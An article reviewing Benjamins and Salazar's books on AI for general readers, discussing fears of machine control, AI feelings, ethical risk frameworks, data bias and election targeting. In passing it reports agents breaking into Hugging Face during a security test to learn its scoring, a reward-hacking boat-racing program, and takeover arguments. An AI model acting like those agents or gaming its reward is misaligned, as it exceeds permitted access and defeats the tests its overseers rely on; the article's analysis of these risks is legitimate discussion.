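# Richard Benjamins and Idoia Salazar's books "El mito del algoritmo" and "El algoritmo y yo"

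## The two books, their authors and how they are built

Richard Benjamins and Idoia Salazar wrote *El mito del algoritmo* ("The myth of the algorithm", 2020) and *El algoritmo y yo* ("The algorithm and I", written in 2021), two Spanish books about artificial intelligence (AI) for readers with no technical training. Anaya Multimedia published both. Benjamins was then an AI specialist at the telecommunications company Telefónica, and Salazar taught at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid. *El mito del algoritmo* examines how much truth there is in common fears about AI, such as that machines will rule people, put them out of work or replace them in love. *El algoritmo y yo* assumes that AI is already part of daily life and gives advice on living with it, with one chapter for each day of the week.

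### The authors and OdiseIA

Benjamins came to the subject from research and industry. According to a biography on Telefónica's business blog, beside his *A new organizational role for Artificial Intelligence*, he has a doctorate in cognitive science from the University of Amsterdam, has written more than 100 scientific articles and was chief data officer at the insurer AXA. At Telefónica he was chief AI and data strategist and founded the "Big Data for Social Good" area, which used data for humanitarian and public purposes. That work clearly influenced the first book. Its longest chapter is about using data against epidemics, disasters and hunger, and one of its examples is a World Bank and Telefónica Research project that estimated poverty in Guatemala from mobile phone records.

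Salazar has a doctorate in journalism, teaches at CEU San Pablo's School of Communication and leads SIMPAIR, a research group on the social impact of AI and robotics, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist* profile of her. Before the two joint books, she had written one on robots and another on the parts of the internet that search engines miss. Both joint books contain many newsroom examples, which she probably contributed.

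The two also helped to found OdiseIA, a Spanish observatory on the social and ethical impact of AI. It is a non-profit association of companies, universities, institutions and individuals, and it held its launch on 17 September 2019 at Google's campus for start-ups in Madrid. Fundación Pablo VI, whose director joined the board alongside Benjamins and Salazar, reported that the observatory was set up because literature, film, a lack of information and a habit of confusing AI with robots had made the public uneasy. Its aim was to guide people towards good uses of the technology. In a second article, the foundation put the ethical question as whether people should let algorithms make important decisions, rather than whether algorithms will be able to. Chapter 3 of the first book has almost the same question as a heading, "I can, but should I?"

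So the books are partly a popular version of OdiseIA's programme. Both authors had a professional interest in the view that AI is manageable if people govern it well, and Benjamins worked for a large company that used AI. This doesn't make the view wrong, but it is useful to know when reading the books' reassurances.

Benjamins was Telefónica's chief responsible AI officer until March 2024. The World Economic Forum's *Richard Benjamins* page, which dates from after he left, lists him as co-founder and vice president of OdiseIA in the heading but as chief executive in the text. EIT Digital, a European innovation organisation, also called him OdiseIA's chief executive when it announced him as chair of its supervisory board.

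Salazar's current post is clearer. In a press release of 5 October 2026, OdiseIA (2026) named her as president and chief executive of OdiseIA4Good, the organisation into which the observatory has evolved. The release announced OdiseIA4Human, an international movement that plans a report on AI and work from 2027 to 2030 and a summit on 23 February 2027. It opens with the argument that people no longer need to ask whether they will live with AI, only how they want to, which could have come from the second book. According to the World Economic Forum's page *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia*, she is also co-chief executive of the company RAIght.ai and has worked with the Spanish government on its AI regulation sandbox, in which companies try out the rules under official supervision. She still speaks to the general public too, as in an interview of 4 December 2026 headlined, in English translation, "No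 AI loves you; it only calculates you", which Baena (2026) published in *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA*.

### What "algorithm" meant in 2020 and 2021

An algorithm, in the plain sense, is a sequence of defined steps that solves a problem, and anyone who follows the steps in order gets the result. It doesn't require a computer or intelligence. The Fundación Telefónica magazine Telos gives three everyday examples: working out a square root by hand, cooking a bean stew and walking to the nearest park.

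In the titles of the two books, "algorithm" has the narrower sense of an AI program, usually one that has learned from data. Most such programs use machine learning. To suggest films for a streaming service, a programmer could write rules by hand, such as "offer a western to anyone who has finished three westerns", but would soon run out of rules. With machine learning, the programmer instead chooses a general formula with many adjustable numbers and gives the computer a record of what people watched and how they rated it. The computer makes a prediction, compares it with what the person actually chose and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the service can use the formula to predict the tastes of people who were not in the record. *El algoritmo y yo* tells readers that someone who consistently gives recommendations one to five stars is supplying the algorithm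 with the data it learns from.

Deep learning is a form of machine learning in which the formula has many layers and often millions of adjustable numbers. These systems do well on images and language, but people can't easily tell from the numbers why a system reached a given result. Salazar and Benjamins return to this difficulty in their advice on medicine.

Most of the AI systems the books describe each did one job. Benjamins and Salazar list many of them at the end of the fourth chapter of their first book. Heliograf, a program at *The Washington Post*, produced about 850 articles in its first year. Betterment, an automated investment service, built a profile of each client and managed the portfolio. Amazon used AI to recommend products and run warehouse robots, and students at Georgia Tech in the United States learned that a helpful teaching assistant was a program. The second book adds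 a *Los Angeles Times* program that published a story, with no human involved, whenever it detected an earthquake in the area.

Automatic journalism of this kind needed orderly data, such as an earthquake's magnitude or a company's earnings, which it turned into simple reports. It couldn't hold a conversation about the news. More general systems existed. In June 2020, OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text. But ChatGPT brought such models to the general public only in November 2022. So when Benjamins and Salazar wrote about artificial companions and teachers, they were mostly extrapolating, and very few of their readers had used anything of the sort.

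### *El mito del algoritmo*: a tale, then a check

The first book's subtitle is *Cuentos y cuentas de la Inteligencia Artificial*, "Tales and accounts of artificial intelligence". It puns on two Spanish words that differ by one letter. A *cuento* is a story, and can suggest a tall tale, while *cuentas* are accounts or sums. The back cover uses the pun to describe the book's method, in which the authors set out the main tales about AI and then clear them up with accounts.

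Chapter 1, for example, opens with Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could mean the end of the human race. A paragraph of science fiction follows, written in the present tense, in which machines run the world, improve themselves and have escaped human control. The authors then identify this scene as a current fear. They call it a myth that need not be false or impossible, but is not true and plausible either, and promise to show why. In chapter 4, they again start with a popular anxiety and then promise to examine whether it has any foundation.

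A box in chapter 2 applies the method to politics. In the popular story, Barack Obama's use of Facebook in the 2012 US presidential campaign was brilliant innovation, while Donald Trump's in 2016 was manipulation. Benjamins and Salazar ask whether the two were so different, and explain how Obama's campaign used the data. Volunteers who signed in to his campaign site through Facebook gave the campaign access to their home town, date of birth, interests and network of friends. The campaign combined this with other voter data in a central database covering tens of millions of Americans, predicted which kinds of people would respond to which messages, and bought Facebook advertising to reach them. All of this complied with Facebook's terms. The method is at its best here because the detail complicates a story that many readers will have taken for granted.

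The accounts of the systems at the end of chapter 4 are thinner. They briefly describe what each product is for but give hardly any evidence of how well it works. The back cover also leans towards prejudging the matter by offering to help readers dismantle their "unfounded fears", although chapter 1 leaves open whether the biggest fear is unfounded.

Anaya Multimedia's website carries long extracts from both books, and the descriptions here follow them. They include the full contents lists and sample pages from most chapters, but only the headings of chapters 3, 6 and 8 of the first book and of Thursday and Sunday in the second. The eight chapters of the first book run as follows:

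1. "Lying machines" asks whether machines could control people, and goes on to fair and explainable decisions and the search for an ethical algorithm.
2. "A transparent world" is about surveillance, personal data and false news, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to build psychological profiles of voters.
3. "War of the machines" has headings on killer robots, on whether a machine should have charge of the red button, and on an alliance of humans and AI against cyberwar.
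4. "Robots 1, Humanity 0" treats the contest between people and machines, and its last heading revises the score to one all.
5. "Data and AI to the rescue!" covers epidemics, natural disasters, famine and the uses of AI against the coronavirus.
6. "Fired by a robot" deals with the supposed apocalypse of the job market, with learning to work alongside machines and with the jobs of the future.
7. "My girlfriend/boyfriend is a robot" asks whether a machine could feel or love, and what follows when it only simulates feeling.
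8. "The day the technological singularity arrived" starts from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and ends with the future of humanity.

The singularity in the last title is a supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves beyond human control. The book ends with an epilogue, a short story about Sybil, a superintelligence that has gained supremacy over humans and cannot understand them.

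The chapter lengths are a little surprising for a book about fears. Chapter 5, on what AI can do for people in trouble, is 48 pages long, while the chapter on war is about 20 and the one on the singularity is 26. The authors were finishing the book in the first year of the pandemic, which may partly explain this.

Twenty-five guests contribute to the book, several with signed pieces between the authors' own pages. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver wrote the prologue. Other guests include Ramón López de Mántaras of Spain's national research council, Patrick Vinck of Harvard and Chema Alonso of Telefónica. Emmanuel Letouzé, director of Data-Pop Alliance, supplied an essay and chapter illustrations. The best of these pieces draw on first-hand knowledge. Claudio Feijoo, for example, who directs a joint Spanish-Chinese campus at Tongji University, describes an ordinary day in a large Chinese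 city, with facial recognition in banks, universities and shops, and image recognition on a pig farm. He notes that Chinese citizens had begun to object to how much biometric data was being collected, but that they always complained to companies and never to the government.

### *El algoritmo y yo*: a week with AI

After sorting true fears from false ones in the first book, Benjamins and Salazar turn to habits in *El algoritmo y yo*. Its subtitle, *GuÍA de convivencia entre seres humanos y artificiales*, means "Guide to coexistence between human and artificial beings", and the capitals in *GuÍA* highlight IA, the Spanish abbreviation for AI. *Convivencia* is the ordinary Spanish word for sharing a home or neighbourhood, and they use it for people and AI systems sharing daily life, with people keeping the final say.

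| Day | Subject | Pages | Among the topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Companions, work and news | 56 | Personal assistants, democracy, automated journalism, "talking" to the dead |
| Tuesday | Health | 42 | Virtual doctors, diagnosis, rare diseases, depression and suicide |
| Wednesday | Education | 46 | Critical thinking, artificial teachers, robots that help people with disabilities |
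| Thursday | Ethics and law | 60 | Seven ethical challenges, responsibility for robots, European regulation |
| Friday | Shopping | 32 | Personalised products, the duties of consumers and companies |
| Saturday | Travel | 38 | Robot-run hotels, transport, carbon emissions, space tourism |
| Sunday | Leisure | 42 | Video games, sport, art, television, sex with robots |

Thursday, which covers ethics, is the longest day. This makes the cause OdiseIA exists to promote central to a book that otherwise looks like a lifestyle guide. Each day ends with a "quick guide to coexistence", and Tuesday's has separate advice for citizens and professionals. Patients should decide explicitly whether to let an AI system use their data, and should feel free to ask the doctor why the system reached its conclusion. Professionals should weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed case, and check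 that the data represent the people they treat.

After Sunday, the book gives seven general recommendations and a "Hippocratic oath for the good use of artificial intelligence". Like the first book, it ends with a short story, this time in two parts named Sophie and Michael. Both books open with a "note from the machine".

The second book has 38 guests, even more than the first. They range from the philosophers Daniel Innerarity and Victoria Camps to Esteban Granero, a former Real Madrid footballer who runs a company called Olocip. Quite a few belong to the authors' own circle, including four listed with posts at OdiseIA and the rector and a dean of Salazar's university. Still, the guests don't always agree with the authors. The physicist José Ignacio Latorre predicts that AI will change people's emotional lives most of all, and that "our best friend will be an algorithm", which is hard to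 reconcile with the authors' closing advice to treat AI as a complement to human relationships.

### Editions and dates

Both books are long, with the index beginning on page 323 of "El mito del algoritmo" and page 364 of "El algoritmo y yo". Neither extract gives a publication date, but both contain clues to when the books were written. The first has a section on the coronavirus. The second discusses the AI law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, and one of its guests looks back five years to a book from 2016.

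Barnes & Noble lists *El mito del algoritmo* as a Spanish-language e-book. The Global CIO Forum's biography *Dr. Idoia Salazar* gives both titles in English, with "Tales and truths" as the first book's subtitle, but these look like translations made for the biography rather than titles of English editions. The publisher's extracts contain no sales figures or reviews, so they don't show how the books were received.

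## What the authors say about machines taking control, having feelings and surpassing people

At the start of the first book, *El mito del algoritmo*, Benjamins and Salazar leave open the possibility that machines will take control. They write that science fiction and the peculiarities of the technology have fed a myth that "no tiene por qué ser falso ni imposible, aunque tampoco verdadero y plausible". This most naturally means that machine rule is possible but unlikely. It could also mean only that the myth *need* not be true and plausible, in which case they are just refusing to take machine rule for granted.

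### The argument about control

Benjamins and Salazar don't present a formal argument, but the chapter openings, the epilogue and the back cover rely on much the same reasoning:

1. Science fiction feeds the fear of machine rule.
2. An AI system is a mere computer program.
3. The future of AI depends on what people do now.
4. So readers can dismantle their unfounded fears and walk confidently into the future.

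The authors' point about science fiction is largely right as history. They suggest that when people think about dangerous AI, they mix news about autonomous weapons with imaginary robots that demand equal rights, as in the 1999 film *Bicentennial Man*. But the origin of a fear doesn't settle whether it is justified. Novelists described journeys to the Moon long before anyone made one. And Stephen Hawking, whose warning opens the chapter, was a physicist making an argument. The back cover mentions him and Elon Musk as people whose warnings fed the apocalyptic vision, but that doesn't answer what they said.

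Hawking argues that once people have fully developed AI, it will run by itself and redesign itself faster and faster. People change only at the pace of biological evolution, so they won't be able to compete and the machines will overtake them. This is also the usual argument for a technological singularity. Its weakest step is "faster and faster", because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, which would slow progress down. Overtaking people also doesn't mean destroying them, which would take power and goals that conflict with human ones. Still, the argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious, angry or shaped like people.

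The book's last chapter, on the singularity, also includes the headings "Controlled autonomy" and "The great crossroads". Four guest writers contributed to the chapter, including Bernhardt L. Trout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The phrase "mere computer program" comes from chapter 4, where Benjamins and Salazar write that the fear of our own creation surpassing us clouds the technical facts. An AI system is a program, but the word "mere" offers little reassurance, because a program can do harm without being conscious of anything. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled thousands of them, far more than he had intended.

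Benjamins developed the point in 2023 in an essay for Bifurcaciones' *Inteligencia artificial*, an issue of a Spanish magazine. He called for "a little Dutch sobriety" about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. More than 30,000 people had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, and prominent AI scientists had asked governments to treat the risk of human extinction as a global priority. Benjamins replied that nobody could say with scientific certainty whether a disaster on that scale was possible. He explained that a language model learns which words go together by guessing missing words in an enormous quantity of text. He argued that it therefore predicts words but has no intentions, common sense, consciousness, ability to reason or grasp of cause and effect. He concluded that people are the cause of any harm, and that there is no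 reason to turn to science-fiction films and "parar todo" (stop everything). He disagreed with researchers who believed that such abilities emerge by themselves in very large models, but added that this was only his opinion.

His account of the training was fair for 2023, if simplified. Developers have since added a lot of trial-and-error training on tasks whose results a computer can check. The claim about reasoning has proved wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude may have no experiences at all, but people can no longer dismiss worries about AI by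 saying that it cannot reason.

The word "program" also covers very different systems. Mayo (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"*, reported for the Spanish news agency EFE that the debate about extinction concerns AI agents, not the familiar chatbots that look things up and write text. An agent receives a goal, chooses its own steps, acts through other software and adjusts to the results. Alicia Ortiz de Zárate, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, told EFE that agents have much more autonomy than generative AI and work with less human supervision.

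In July 2026, according to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Benjamins could still call people the cause, because people built the agents and set the test. He also allows for unintended harm, since he wants companies to work out each system's possible negative effects before they use it. That is much harder when the system takes steps its makers didn't foresee.

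Other experts still share much of his view. Cristian Canton, who leads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre and used to be an AI chief at Meta, said in September 2026 that AI is "not going to kill us all" and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions, as del Castillo reported in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in their book, published in Spanish as *Si alguien la crea todos moriremos* ("If anyone builds it, we will all die"). Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, partly disagrees with them in the publisher's own publicity for the book. He thinks they are wrong to predict extinction but right about the challenge posed by the arrival of advanced AI systems with goals of their own. In the same publicity, the philosopher Hugo Viciana adds that the engineers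 who build these systems don't fully understand them. Sevilla's position is probably the hardest one for Benjamins and Salazar to answer, because he still sees a problem of control even though he rejects the prediction of extinction.

The remaining claim, that the future depends on what people do now, is the best part of the books' case. But it is hard to reconcile with their promise to dispel fears, because if bad decisions today could lead to machines taking control, the fear of that has some foundation.

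The authors could fairly reply that they never say machine rule can't happen, and that they write in the introduction to their epilogue that nobody knows what AI will bring. They object to fatalism, since a reader who thinks the machines will win anyway has no reason to vote, study or complain about anything. Salazar's organisation, OdiseIA, was still making this case in October 2026, when it asked for less "paralysing fear" and more shared responsibility. On this reading, the first book is a call to act on a risk, so "unfounded" was a poor word for the back cover.

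In the closing advice of *El algoritmo y yo*, Benjamins and Salazar tell readers to keep making their own decisions. They argue that people's muscles weakened when machines took over heavy work, and that phones now store the numbers people used to know by heart. People who let algorithms decide too often, they warn, may become "muy fáciles de dominar" (very easy to dominate). The authors predict "gyms of the mind" as a remedy. They add that readers always bear the final responsibility for following a recommendation, "at least for now".

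This is a more believable route to losing control than a robot uprising, because no machine has to want power. But mental exercise only protects a person deciding whether to follow a machine's advice. It doesn't affect how fast companies build stronger systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, addressed that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which would slow the step that Hawking's argument depends on. Amodei opposes a general pause, as Benjamins did in 2023, but unlike Benjamins he wants the state to be able to stop particular projects.

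### From competition to a draw

Besides losing control of machines, people fear being surpassed by them, which is the subject of chapter 4 of the first book, "Robots 1, Humanity 0". Benjamins and Salazar begin with the Olympic Games of 776 BC and the runner who died after bringing news of victory from Marathon to Athens. People have always competed, they argue, and this can make them better as long as they treat their rivals with empathy. A machine rival, however, makes people curious or amazed at first, and afraid once it pulls ahead. Benjamins and Salazar then ask whether people need to compete with machines at all, and go on through a part headed "Symbiosis" to the final score, "Humans, 1 – Robots, 1". By then they have stopped comparing people with machines and instead list products that already help people to work faster or better.

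The sensible idea here is that a machine can surpass people at a task without defeating them in any sense that matters. People still compete in weightlifting, for example, even though cranes can lift more than any weightlifter.

The draw is less convincing, since it lasts only while the human partner has something to add. For some years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a good player working with a chess program could do better than the program alone. Then the programs improved, and the human came to add very little. Alpöge describes a similar change within a single project, the Riemann proof. He guided the approach, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions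 or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave the model just one prompt for most problems, which is hard to call symbiosis.

So "collaboration" was a fair description of the single-task systems of 2020, but a weaker prediction. People can still choose to keep a human in charge of a task, though they will increasingly need reasons other than the machine's inability to do it alone.

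### Sophia, love and simulation

The main example in the chapter "My girlfriend/boyfriend is a robot" is Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. Its face can show more than 60 kinds of feeling while it talks to interviewers, and Saudi Arabia made it the first robot citizen in the world. Benjamins and Salazar attribute the decision partly to the "irrationality and exoticism" that surround the technology, and they object that the robot had more rights than Saudi women. They also mention critics who say citizenship is more than a signed paper, since it requires an identity and at least some fingerprints. It brings rights, such as voting and marrying, and duties, such as paying tax on one's work, and they ask whether Sophia will ever pay it.

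The mockery is deserved, because a government granted the status without anyone having to show that the robot understood or felt anything. The episode is therefore evidence only about publicity. The authors are less sceptical about the robot itself. They take the technical description from its creator, David Hanson, and write that Sophia can "understand human language". By their own method, they should have checked this claim. The software analysed conversations and extracted data to improve later replies, which does not show that it understood them.

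In her own 2023 essay for Bifurcaciones, Salazar wrote that AI currently has neither feelings nor emotions, although people can increasingly simulate them. She thought it hard to predict whether machines would ever have real ones. Either way, she argued, people and AI will need rules of coexistence, new laws and a specific ethics.

She offered little evidence for her firm claim, the one about the present, although there is a good argument for it. A language model has learned from a lot of text in which people declare their love, so it would produce such declarations whether or not it felt anything. Its words are therefore poor evidence of feeling, but they aren't evidence against it either, and philosophers disagree about what would be. John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and that a simulated mind isn't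 a mind either. His opponents reply that some simulations are the real thing, since a simulated calculation is a calculation. They disagree about which of these love resembles. José Ignacio Latorre, the physicist who contributed to *El algoritmo y yo*, leaves the question open. He ends his piece with Denis Diderot's challenge to prove that a soul cannot unite with a machine.

Salazar still agreed with Searle in December 2026. The headline of her EFE interview, that no AI loves you and it "only calculates you", is blunter than her 2023 statement, which she qualified with "hoy por hoy" ("for now"). Baena's more measured summary is that AI models can simulate empathy and affection, but people should not confuse the responses with emotions. "Only calculates" is circular as a theory of mind, because it presupposes that calculation and feeling exclude each other. It is still sound advice for somebody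 who is growing attached to a chatbot, because that person has no good evidence that the affection is returned.

Telling people that a software companion has no feelings won't always loosen their attachment to it, though. In her 2023 essay, Salazar describes Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man who spent more than 17,000 euros on a wedding to Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer who appears at home as a hologram in a glass case. The marriage has no legal force, but Kondo has a certificate from the company behind the character declaring that the two married "beyond dimensions", and Salazar remarks that this seems to be more than enough for him. He must have known that Miku was a hologram, so a person can love a companion while knowing that it is software.

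Loneliness is part of the reason. The second book's Monday chapter, on artificial companions, has a part called "Never alone again", and Latorre expects kind artificial voices to look after old people and ease their isolation. Benjamins and Salazar advise treating AI only as a complement to human relationships, but this is more a hope than a forecast. Salazar says Miku's makers describe it as an escape to a parallel world without pain, malice or arguments, and no human partner can compete with that. She and Benjamins partly admit this difficulty when they add that people must guide the algorithms now or else promote a dystopian future.

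### Sybil and the question of extinction

The first book ends with an epilogue about Sybil, a conscious superintelligence that rules at the end of the twenty-first century. "I exist and I am conscious of my existence," it repeats to itself. Sybil isn't cruel. It believes that humanity was rushing towards extinction and that its rule is preventing this, and it can't see why those "ridiculous humans" object. It once tried to become human to understand how they reason. This was its first failure at anything, and it goes back through its memories to find out why it failed.

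Benjamins and Salazar introduce this story as an allegory and ask whether the technology in it is out of control, or the people are. It is a better account of the danger than the robot tyrants of chapter 1. Sybil has a goal that most people would share and enough power to pursue it, but doesn't understand why people might want to decide for themselves. The plot would still work without the line about consciousness, so Benjamins and Salazar's own story is a good argument against the idea that a "mere program" can't rule anyone. José Luis Fernández Fernández, an ethicist at Comillas Pontifical University, described a similar danger in his essay for Bifurcaciones. He wrote that AI might change from a human product into "lord of the world" and impose a destiny on the species as if it were inevitable. He argued that people can take control, and therefore should.

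Salazar has since made a claim that resembles Sybil's justification for its power, which is that it prevents extinction. In September 2026, during a public argument about whether AI could wipe people out, she told EFE that humanity will disappear if it doesn't use AI, according to the headline of Casado (2026), *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA)*. The summary beneath the headline is milder, saying that the world can't deal with global problems such as climate change and health crises without the best technology. That is easy to accept, but it doesn't follow that humanity would die out without AI. Even if it did, AI could be both necessary and dangerous, as nuclear materials are in medicine. Unlike Sybil, Salazar wants people to choose how they use the technology, a choice they have lost in the story.

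## Ethical risks and who should answer for them

The ethics chapter of the second book, *El algoritmo y yo*, follows an academic paper that its authors had already written. Benjamins and Salazar García (2020), in *Towards a framework for understanding societal and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sort the risks of AI into seven challenges and suggest who should deal with each. (García is Salazar's second surname.)

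They gathered the challenges from government and industry white papers, magazine reports, and articles found by keyword search in the Scopus and Web of Science databases. They also took part in two expert forums, including the European Commission's AI Alliance. They don't say how many documents they read or how they grouped the concerns, so another team could easily have arrived at a different number of challenges. No reference in the paper is later than 2018.

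| Challenge | Who should act | Proposed action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted side effects | Mostly companies | Check data for bias, work on explainable algorithms, design for privacy |
| Liability | Governments | Discuss liability for self-learning systems |
| Unknown consequences | Companies and governments | Retrain employees, adapt schools, review the welfare system |
| Relations between people and robots | Governments | Study which relations are possible |
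| Concentration of power and wealth | Governments | Look for ways to depend less on a few technology giants |
| Intentional misuse | Governments | Strengthen cybersecurity units with AI and data |
| Weapons and warfare | Governments | Discuss how far to go with "killer robots" |

This scheme assigns technical fixes to companies and nearly everything else to governments, though often only for discussion or study. None of the seven actions requires a company to compensate anyone or give up a product. The boldest proposal, which is not among the seven, is for international organisations with authority over important AI projects. Benjamins and Salazar compare these to the bodies that oversee aviation.

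### What the list leaves out

*El algoritmo y yo* repeats the challenges in the same order but renames "unknown consequences" as the future of work and social benefits. The new title is more accurate, because the paper's entry dealt only with unemployment, a robot tax and a basic income. But the list no longer has an entry, even in name, for unforeseen consequences.

The most serious omission is the risk that a system will pursue a goal its makers didn't intend, which can happen without bad data or bad intentions. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners* and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score meant racing well. Instead, the program circled a lagoon indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. This example was public well before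 Benjamins and Salazar finished gathering their sources.

Benjamins and Salazar come close to the problem when they discuss liability and write that manufacturers may not foresee what a self-learning system does. But they treat this as a question of who pays afterwards. They also suggest mathematical proof that safety-critical systems work correctly in all circumstances. Such proof would be valuable, but somebody first has to define "correctly", which is the step that went wrong with the boat.

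The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't fit any of the seven challenges well either. Nobody had told them to, so it wasn't intentional misuse, and a check for biased data wouldn't have prevented it. Controlling machines smarter than people isn't one of the challenges, and the paper's conclusion mentions such machines only as the probable final deadline for solving the seven.

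### How unwanted side effects arise

The list is much better on the faults of ordinary systems. Benjamins and Salazar García group these faults under FATE, a common abbreviation for fair, accountable, transparent and explainable AI.

Suppose a bank trains a system on its past loans to predict who will repay. The data may represent some groups poorly, as in the paper's example of a study of school performance that uses mostly white schools and so reveals little about the others. The bank may also delete race and religion from its records to keep them out of the decision. But if people of one religion live mainly in certain districts, the postcode still carries much of the deleted information, and the system will use it if it helps to predict repayment. The paper calls machine learning "objective" because it finds whatever relation is in the data, but the word overstates the case, since people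 chose the data and what to predict.

Benjamins and Salazar's remedy is to look for variables that correlate with the sensitive ones. But to do this, the bank needs to know its customers' race or religion, which privacy law protects. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July, is meant to resolve this conflict. It allows companies to process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if other data won't do, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

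*El algoritmo y yo* gives a medical example. If records of psychological treatment contain far more white patients than Black ones, an algorithm could learn that mainly white people need help. A health service that used it to decide whom to offer treatment would then discriminate by race. Benjamins and Salazar advise making sure that the data represent the people the system will serve.

This wouldn't be enough in their own example. The records show who received treatment, not who needed it. If Black patients had more trouble getting treatment, even a perfectly representative set of records would reproduce the injustice. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented a real case of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). A program widely used in the United States chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The health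 system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The solution was to predict illness instead of cost.

Deep learning adds the problem of unexplained decisions. The paper gives the example of a "robo-judge" ruling on a dispute between a customer and a health insurer, and argues that such a ruling is unacceptable without an explanation. This is right, because people can't appeal against reasons they haven't been given. The second book advises asking the doctor why the system reached its conclusion, but the doctor may not know. A sensible doctor would then have to say so and rely on other evidence.

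Loss of privacy is the remaining side effect, and FATE doesn't really cover it, because a system could be fair and fully explained while holding far too much information about everyone. The paper's most interesting proposal is to send algorithms to the data. A researcher who wants to know how many people left a flooded town would send the phone company a program, and the company would run it on its own computers and send back only the total.

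Benjamins and Salazar García also argue that companies need explicit consent to use personal data, but not to use aggregated, anonymous data. Aggregation matters because totals for a whole district are much safer than individual records with the names removed. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people without their names, and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. The second book should have explained the difference between aggregating data and removing names when it appealed to patients to donate anonymised data because it "can save lives".

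### Choosing between errors

A system that makes fewer mistakes isn't always the better one. *El algoritmo y yo* gives COVID-19 as an example. A false positive needlessly confines a healthy person and their family, while a false negative lets an infected person go out and infect others. Benjamins and Salazar consider the false negative much worse, so they object to data scientists who simply minimise both.

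The book gives no figures, but invented ones make the point clearer. Imagine two tests used on the same group of people:

| Test (invented numbers) | Infected people missed | Healthy people confined | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts as 3 false alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 120 |
| B | 2 | 60 | 62 | 66 | 80 |

Test A makes less than half as many errors as B. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss counts as *k*, the weighted total is 10*k* + 20 for A and 2*k* + 60 for B. These are equal when *k* is 5, so B is better if a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm.

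A and B could even be the same program. Many systems produce a score, and someone chooses how high it must be to raise the alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more infected people but also confines more healthy ones.

The value of *k* can't be calculated. The paper says that in health, justice and transport the choice belongs to the field concerned, or is even a political one, which is a strong argument for involving people other than programmers. The book's own answer is a little hasty, though. It says the harm of a false positive is limited to the family, but a cleaner who loses two weeks' pay might set *k* lower than an official who works from home.

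### Facebook data in elections

In their first book, Benjamins and Salazar compare Obama's Facebook campaign of 2012 with Trump's of 2016 and note that Obama's kept to the site's terms. The main difference is deception. According to WLRN's *How Does Cambridge Analytica Flap Compare With Obama's Campaign Tactics?* (2018), a radio interview with one of Obama's organisers, Cambridge Analytica was accused of misrepresenting why it wanted people's data and of taking the data of millions without consent. Obama's volunteers at least knew they were dealing with a campaign. The fact-checking site Snopes rated as false the claim that the two campaigns used the same tactics. But the volunteers' friends hadn't agreed to anything either, so Benjamins and Salazar were right to question the flattering account of Obama's campaign.

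Benjamins and Salazar are less careful about what Cambridge Analytica achieved. They write that its detailed psychological profiles made manipulation possible and that false news reached people already inclined to believe it, resulting in "clear manipulation". They add that big data and machine learning give any organisation the same power. But the company had every reason to advertise such power, and even during the scandal, SecurityWeek reported that it was unclear whether its techniques had changed the 2016 result.

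Later evidence made the claim look weaker. In October 2020, after a three-year investigation, the UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported to Parliament that the company had mostly used widely available methods and that some people inside it doubted the accuracy of its predictions. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election.

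*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz and colleagues, found that matching advertisements to personality led to up to 50% more purchases. But the advertisements were for things like cosmetics, and buying a lipstick is a much smaller step than changing sides in a presidential election. Cambridge Analytica is good evidence of an abuse of privacy but poor evidence of mind control, and Benjamins and Salazar should have separated the two.

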